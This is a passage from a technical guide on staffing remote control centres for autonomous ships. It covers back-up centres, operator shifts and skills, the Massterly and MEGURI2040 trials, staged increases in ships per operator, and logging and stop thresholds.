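A company should test each fallback by cutting the link at sea, with a crew on board ready to step in. One successful stop in a calm bay covers only one of the nine cases in the table. The company should test the ship both loaded and empty. If a trial in heavy weather would be too dangerous, it can combine a simulation with measurements from milder conditions, and set the voyage's weather limit well within the conditions it has tested.

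### When the whole centre fails

A fire, power failure or cyberattack at the control centre can cut it off from every ship at once. The ships' own links may still work, so a back-up centre can take over if it has staff as well as equipment.

Suppose the back-up centre is an unstaffed office half an hour away. If five operators travel there and each takes over six ships, at two minutes per ship, the last ships are without an operator for 42 minutes. Every ship must therefore be able to operate safely on its own for at least that long, wherever it is.

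Two centres that are always staffed would respond faster. But if each has 15 ships and three operators, the failure of one leaves the other with 30 ships, or ten per operator. To stay within six ships per operator, each centre would need five operators at all times, or ten in all. A company that finds this too expensive could rely on fallback states for ships in open water and keep enough spare operators for ships near land.

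A centre on fire may be unable to hand over control of its ships, so the back-up centre needs a way to take control without a handover. If the first centre is still working, two centres could then control one ship, so the ship itself has to enforce the Code's rule that only one place controls it at a time. The back-up centre also should not depend on the same network or run the same software update, or one fault could disable both centres.

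Under the UK framework, operators should be able to transfer ships to a back-up centre, and managers should prepare their teams to act as a back-up centre themselves. The framework also covers evacuation of the control room. The most useful drill combines evacuation and transfer by ordering the team out without warning and timing how long it takes until every ship has an operator again.

### Shifts, nights and breaks

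IMO leaves labour and social questions about remote operators to the International Labour Organization. The UK framework requires operators to know what causes fatigue and what to do if they are unfit for watch, but its competence tables set no maximum shift. Evidence from remote operation at sea is also scarce. *Human Factor Issues in Remote Ship Operations* (2021) looked for lessons in the remote operation of drones, cranes, trains, cars and mining equipment as well as ships.

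Air traffic control is a closer model for remote operators' hours than the international minimum for seafarers, which is 10 hours of rest in any 24. That minimum would allow a 14-hour working day, which poorly suits someone who watches screens and then has to travel home. British air traffic controllers have traditionally worked no more than about two hours at a position before a break of at least half an hour. They are usually busier than somebody watching ships in mid-ocean, but a quiet watch does not justify longer spells, because attention can fade within half an hour when little happens.

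If five operators each take a half-hour break after every two hours on watch, they need 2.5 hours of cover in every 2.5-hour cycle. One relief operator would have to cover breaks continuously, without getting a break. MUNIN's plan had one relief operator for every five operators, so under this rule that person could not also be the reserve for emergencies.

Breaks also create transfers, because each ship passes to a relief operator and back. If an operator supervising six ships takes three breaks in an eight-hour shift, there are 36 transfers, which take 72 minutes at two minutes each. The centre can shorten them by giving each group of ships the same relief operator throughout the shift, and should postpone a break if one of the ships is about to meet traffic.

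Accident research in other industries generally finds higher risks at night and in the later hours of long shifts. A centre should therefore be able to justify its limit on ships per operator for five in the morning as well as for the early afternoon. It can use eight-hour shifts, avoid long runs of nights and assign fewer ships before dawn. A reserve operator should be awake and in the building, because someone asleep at home cannot respond within a time budget of six minutes.

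MacKinnon and colleagues suggested avoiding night work by passing control of ships between centres around the world, so that the centre in control is always in daylight. With three centres, 30 ships would need 90 transfers a day. A single centre also changes shifts three times a day, but control stays at the same site, so there are fewer ways to lose it. Passing ships between centres replaces some of the risk of fatigue with a risk of failed transfers, and nobody has shown which is greater.

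Porathe suggests mixing port entries and busy waters with quiet ocean passages within a shift. Much of this can be predicted from geography and normal traffic patterns. This may reduce boredom, but it also means more transfers and less familiarity with each ship. A company could limit these drawbacks by changing an operator's ships only at the scheduled breaks.

### Keeping ship-handling skills

Operators lose skills they rarely use. In the 30-ship example, each of the 30 operators in a pool handles about 12 serious events a year. If better software made such events ten times rarer, each would handle about one a year.

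Having a specialist handle events spreads practice unevenly. If five people take turns as the specialist, each handles about 70 events a year. The other 25 operators share the 15 events a year that happen while the specialist is busy, so each gets one about every 20 months. Their lack of practice is especially risky because they step in only when two ships are in trouble at once.

Jung and colleagues propose that operators first qualify as ships' officers, then take a 15-week basic course in remote operation and 15 weeks of in-service training. This would give the first generation a good foundation, but MacKinnon and colleagues expect manoeuvring experience to decline as autonomous ships spread. Later recruits may have spent little time steering a ship, and even experienced captains lose skill after years of only monitoring ships.

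Operators should practise in simulators that model the particular ships they supervise, including with faulty sensors and a slow link. The UK government's *RO Training Descriptor* includes guidance on using simulators and a set of generic emergency checklists, which a centre could use to build its first exercises. Operators also need some practice with real ships, such as steering by heading and speed in open water while a colleague watches the rest of the group.

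Remote ship operation has no established interval for such practice. Airline pilots generally need three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. A centre could start with a similar rule of three takeovers in 90 days, real or simulated, and shorten the interval if performance drops between sessions. An operator who misses the target could still watch ships, but should not count as the person available to take one over.

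## Raising the number in service, step by step

A number of ships that was safe in the calculation and the simulator can still be too many in service, so a company should add one ship at a time and be ready to remove it. Massterly, a joint venture between Kongsberg Maritime and the Norwegian shipping group Wilhelmsen, has gone from one ship per operator to three in this way. But it moved the chief engineer's job ashore, so its experience doesn't show how many uncrewed ships one operator can safely navigate.

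### From one ship to three in Norway

Massterly's control centre is in Horten, on the Oslofjord. Its Chief-to-Shore project covers the electric container ship Yara Birkeland and two electric barges, Marit and Therese, which belong to the grocery company ASKO.

| Date | Step | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Approval in principle of the concept | DNV, perhaps with the Norwegian Maritime Authority |
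| July 2025 | One ship per operator | Press reports name nobody |
| October 2025 | Two ships per operator | Press reports name nobody |
| February 2026 | Trial with three ships | Press reports mention internal testing but no approval |

An approval in principle is a judgement that a concept could meet the rules, made before tests of the finished system. Kongsberg Maritime credited this one to DNV alone, while Ship Technology reported that the Norwegian Maritime Authority also gave it. Both bodies were due to oversee the tests that followed, so they probably also approved the two steps in 2025. Workboat365 gives the dates of those steps but doesn't name an approver.

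The evidence behind each step is just as unclear. Kongsberg Maritime planned to follow DNV's guidelines for autonomous and remotely operated ships and for remote engineering, so the assessors had criteria. But neither its announcement nor Workboat365's report contains test results, such as the number of alerts or how quickly the engineer answered them. An outsider cannot tell why three months with one ship justified adding a second, or four months with two justified adding a third. The assessors may have been more demanding than the company expected. Kongsberg Maritime hoped for full approval before the end of 2024, but it had agreed to a two-year trial, according to Ship & Boat International's *Shifting the chief engineer role from ship to shore* (2024).

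The people who navigate the ships stayed on board. Crew Mirror's *Massterly Achieves Simultaneous Supervision of Three Ships from Shore* reports that during the first three-ship shift, technician Kenneth Vestly sat in the control centre while a captain and a navigator followed the trial from the Therese. Vestly told Workboat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". The trial is therefore weak evidence that one person could supervise three ships without crews, even in an engineer's role.

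Before any of the steps in 2025, a 2024 Kongsberg publicity article about the centre described Roger Holm, Massterly's chief operating officer, as having three autonomous vessels to oversee from Horten, though "oversee" must have meant something weaker then.

By June 2026 the three ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. Marit still carried two people while awaiting final approval to cross the fjord without a crew. The partners want to bring the navigator ashore next, and then the captain.

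When the navigator's job moves ashore, the number of ships per operator should start again at one. Engineering was easier to share across ships because much of it was already watching automatic systems. Holm's slides, *Greener, smarter and safer shipping through autonomy*, show software replacing the lookout and the helmsman, an operator ashore replacing the officer of the watch, and a supervisor replacing the master, with three operators under one supervisor. Massterly would then need to limit the number of ships for each supervisor as well as for each operator.

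Massterly was also still developing its fleet dashboards and traffic-light displays when it began the three-ship trial. Better screens should help, but a company that changes them during a trial has to separate the results from before and after each change. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether operators improved because of the screens or because of practice.

### Other ships that share a centre

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme comes closer to having ships share a navigator. Before the trials began, the Nippon Foundation (2024), which finances the programme, planned for a shore centre in Nishinomiya to support four ships at once. In a public demonstration in March 2026, the centre supported two ships: the container ship Genbu at a pier in Tokyo and the ferry Olympia Dream Seto in the Seto Inland Sea, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on Nippon.com.

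A centre that supervises two ships may not have one person supervising both. According to the Japanese shipping company NYK (2026), the centre's functions include fleet monitoring, navigation support, engine support and voyage planning. The Nippon Foundation's *World's First "Mobile Fleet Operation Center" Completed* (2025) describes separate booths for a navigator and an engineer in the programme's mobile centre. The ferry also has a crew, and Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* describes the shore system as a link between an office and the ferry's bridge.

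All four ships in the programme now have Japanese certificates for autonomous operation under certain conditions. The classification society ClassNK issued the certificate for the cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2 on 27 January 2026, and the transport ministry passed the ship on 9 February, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026). These certificates cover what each ship can do by itself, so they do not permit one person to supervise all four.

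The programme's early trials give a rare hint of how often such ships need a person. On a 790-kilometre round trip, the autonomous system's usage rate was 97.4 per cent on the way out and 99.7 per cent on the way back, according to the Nippon Foundation (2025). Hokuren Maru No. 2 averaged 96 per cent in its first tests. If that figure is a share of time, people did the system's work for an average of 2.4 minutes an hour. With nobody on board, this work would fall to the operator ashore. If that operator supervised three ships, then about 8 per cent of the time when one ship needed help, the operator would already be busy with one of the other two. This is twice as often as in the earlier overlap example. The percentages do not measure how long each gap lasted, and the developers have improved the system since those tests.

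Uncrewed survey vessels provide experience of operating with nobody on board, but much less of one operator supervising several vessels. Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* reports that the move from one operator per vessel to several vessels per operator is only beginning. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel, inspects gas infrastructure between Britain and Norway. The Norwegian Maritime Authority certified it, DNV surveyed it, and Britain accepted the Norwegian certificate, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). The agency calls the vessel "fully autonomous", but SINTEF uses it as an example of remote operation, so an assessor would have to find out how much its operators do.

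Accepting another country's certificate avoids duplicate surveys, and it makes sense for equipment that works the same way in both countries' waters. But the number of ships one operator can safely supervise depends on the traffic, so the second country should check that number separately.

Remotely steered barges in Belgium and Germany, such as those of the Antwerp company Seafar, are a weaker comparison because their captains steer the barges rather than supervise them. A company could run many barges from one building without any captain supervising two at once.

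| Operation | Ships per operator | Crew on board | Function ashore | Waters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massterly | 3, in a trial | Yes, for navigation | Machinery | Short routes among commercial ships and pleasure craft |
| MEGURI2040 | Unclear; 2 per centre in a demonstration | Yes, at least on the ferry | Navigation and engine support | Japanese coast, including busy inland waters |
| Reach Remote 1 | Unclear; no evidence of sharing | No | Remote operation of the vessel | North Sea |
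| Ocean Infinity's coastal surveillance | Unclear; several vessels per centre | Possibly none | Monitoring and intervention | Middle Eastern coast |

None of these operations is a precedent for one navigator supervising several uncrewed cargo ships, so a company that wants to do this will have to produce its own evidence.

### Stating the claim

A company that wants to go from two ships per operator to three should first write down what it claims. For example:

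> One navigator may supervise three uncrewed sister ships running software version 4.2 between the outer buoys of ports X and Y if visibility is above two miles, winds are below 30 knots, and a second navigator in the same room can take over any ship within two minutes.

Every condition in this sentence can change, and permission to supervise three ships should lapse if any of them changes. A claim without these conditions, such as "Our operators can handle three ships", would be much harder to disprove and therefore much less useful.

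In *The MASS Code*, an opinion article in The Maritime Executive, Ramidi argues that companies should staff for credible worst-case demand rather than average workload. A company's claim that one operator can safely supervise three ships should therefore cover the most demanding watch it intends to run with three. Ramidi also recommends a map of who may change the voyage plan, override the automation, declare a communications emergency and authorise operation in a degraded mode. Where ships share an operator, the map should also name who may reduce the number of ships during a watch.

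### A second operator as a shadow

In the first stage, a second operator, the shadow, sits at another workstation and can take over at any moment. The shadow makes the trial safer and can also help measure how much supervising several ships delays the operator. Suppose the shadow watches only one of the three ships, a different one on each watch, and notes when each encounter first needs attention. If the shadow regularly notices a danger two minutes before the operator does, supervising the other two ships probably delays the operator by about two minutes. The company can then check whether the time budget allows for that delay.

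The shadow should not prompt the operator, and the company should count every time the shadow has to step in as a failure of the three-ship arrangement. In the next stage, the shadow works on other tasks in another room but can still step in within the two minutes stated in the claim. The final stage uses only the staff that the company will have in normal service. Good results from the first stage cannot replace the final stage, because the shadow gives the operator help that is not part of the claim.

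The company should measure the length of each stage in events rather than months. In the earlier example, where each ship needs the operator for 30 minutes once a day, two ships produce about 15 overlapping demands a year. Massterly's second and third steps were four months apart, and in that time two ships would produce only about five. Waiting for 60 overlapping demands would take nearly four years.

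A company can speed this up by staging some overlaps on live ships. While the operator handles a real but routine request from ship A in open water, a trainer sends an exercise alert for ship B without warning. The shadow watches both ships, and the exercise system must be unable to send commands to either. Such drills cannot reproduce the danger of a real emergency, but they show how the operator switches between ships with real data and a real workload.

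Supervising ships is also easier in some months than in others. A trial in the Oslofjord from October to February would miss the summer's pleasure boats. The company could add a summer stage or limit the approval to the months it has tested.

### Why accident-free voyages prove little

Suppose conventional ships on a route have one serious collision or grounding every 50 ship-years, a rate chosen only for illustration. Three autonomous ships share an operator, make ten crossings a day each, and have no accidents for a year. The company can truthfully advertise nearly 11,000 accident-free voyages, but it has only three ship-years of evidence. If accidents are independent of each other:

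> chance of no accidents = e^(−accidents per ship-year × ship-years)

| Actual danger compared with a conventional ship | Accidents expected in the year | Chance of an accident-free year |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.06 | 94% |
| 5 times as high | 0.30 | 74% |
| 10 times as high | 0.60 | 55% |

Even if the arrangement were ten times as dangerous as a conventional ship, it would probably get through its first year without an accident. The company would need about 150 ship-years without an accident, or 50 years with three ships, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no more dangerous. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 237 ship-years.

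An accident-free record is even weaker evidence of safety when a crew is present or someone is shadowing the operator, because they may have prevented accidents that the operator would not have. The company needs to count events that would precede an accident and are common enough to measure.

### What to log, and when to stop

The log should record every alert, when the operator opened it, when the ship became safe, and what else the operator was doing. It should also record when each transfer between operators starts and ends, because a ship can be without an effective supervisor during the transfer. The software should collect as much of this as possible, because operators who know that five late responses will end the trial have a reason not to report them all.

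The company should set thresholds before it adds the ship. The values below are examples for three ships, to adapt to each service:

| Indicator | Investigate | Return to two ships immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Response to urgent alerts | Typical spare time falls by a third compared with two ships | Any response too late for the time budget |
| Overlapping demands | 8 in 30 days | 12 in 30 days |
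| Transfers | Any that takes longer than planned | Any that leaves a ship without an operator |
| Commands | The operator selects the wrong ship but notices in time | Any command reaches the wrong ship |
| Missed problems | The shadow notices a minor problem first | The shadow or crew has to prevent harm |
| Fallback states | A ship enters one because the operator is busy | Any fallback state fails |

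The overlap thresholds follow from the earlier figure of 46 overlaps a year for three ships, or about 3.75 in 30 days. Chance alone would produce eight or more in about 4 per cent of such periods, so the company would investigate a false alarm roughly once every two years. Chance would produce twelve or more in only about one period in 2,000. A much more likely explanation would be that the ships need help more often than the company assumed, or that something is making them call at the same time.

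A low count can also be misleading, because someone may have raised the alarm limits so that the ships send the operator fewer alerts. This improves the statistics but leaves the operator less informed. The log should therefore include every change to the alert settings.

### When to lower the number

The company should lower the number of ships per operator before a known change as well as after a bad result. If it updates the collision-avoidance software, operators no longer know exactly what the ships will do, and their earlier response times may not apply. Each operator could go back to two ships until they have handled a set number of encounters using the new version. The last shadow stage is a reasonable test before they return to three.

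A new route requires new evidence about traffic, links and fallback states, but operators do not have to relearn the workstation, so the company may be able to start at two ships instead of one. If the crew leaves the ship, the operator's job changes so much that the company should start again at one.

Traffic can increase too gradually for anyone to notice. If each ship starts calling 25 per cent more often, overlaps rise by 56 per cent (1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56). Every month, the company should compare the current call rate with the one in its claim, both overall and for the busiest hours.

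Ten operators can supervise 30 ships at three ships each. If the number is lowered to two, the company needs five more operators or has to keep ten ships in port. A company without five spare operators should decide in advance which ten ships will stop and where they can wait safely. Otherwise, managers will be tempted to dismiss a missed threshold as a one-off.

The operator or the supervisor on watch should be able to lower the number immediately, without asking a manager. Raising it again, even after a quiet week, should require an explanation of what went wrong and approval from the person or authority that first approved it.

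### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor should start with the approval document, because a press report that someone "granted approval" may leave out the approver, the function and the conditions. After that, the most useful records are:

- the written claim and the thresholds, with the dates on which the company set them
- the full log, including uneventful hours and discarded data
- the roster, which shows who else was available during each event
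- every intervention by a shadow or by the crew
- changes to the software, screens and alert settings
- occasions on which the company lowered the number, and how long that took

The last item is easy to overlook. If a company has a bad-weather limit but has never applied it through a whole winter, the assessor should compare the log with the weather records.

Reach Subsea had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on crewed vessels, according to Fenstad (2026), in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*. A company that proposes to share an operator between ships should have to show the same for each ship while the operator is busy with another. Ramidi's training measures would also work here, since they cover decision quality, the timing of interventions and how well the operator recovers the situation.

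The assessor should also sit through a busy watch and a night watch, because some signs of overload never appear in summary reports. Operators may acknowledge alerts in batches without opening the ship's screen, or approve a long voyage plan within seconds. They may leave radio calls unanswered, put off breaks, or write all their log entries at the end of the shift. If colleagues regularly take a ship "for a few minutes" without recording the transfer, the centre is running with fewer ships per operator than it reports.
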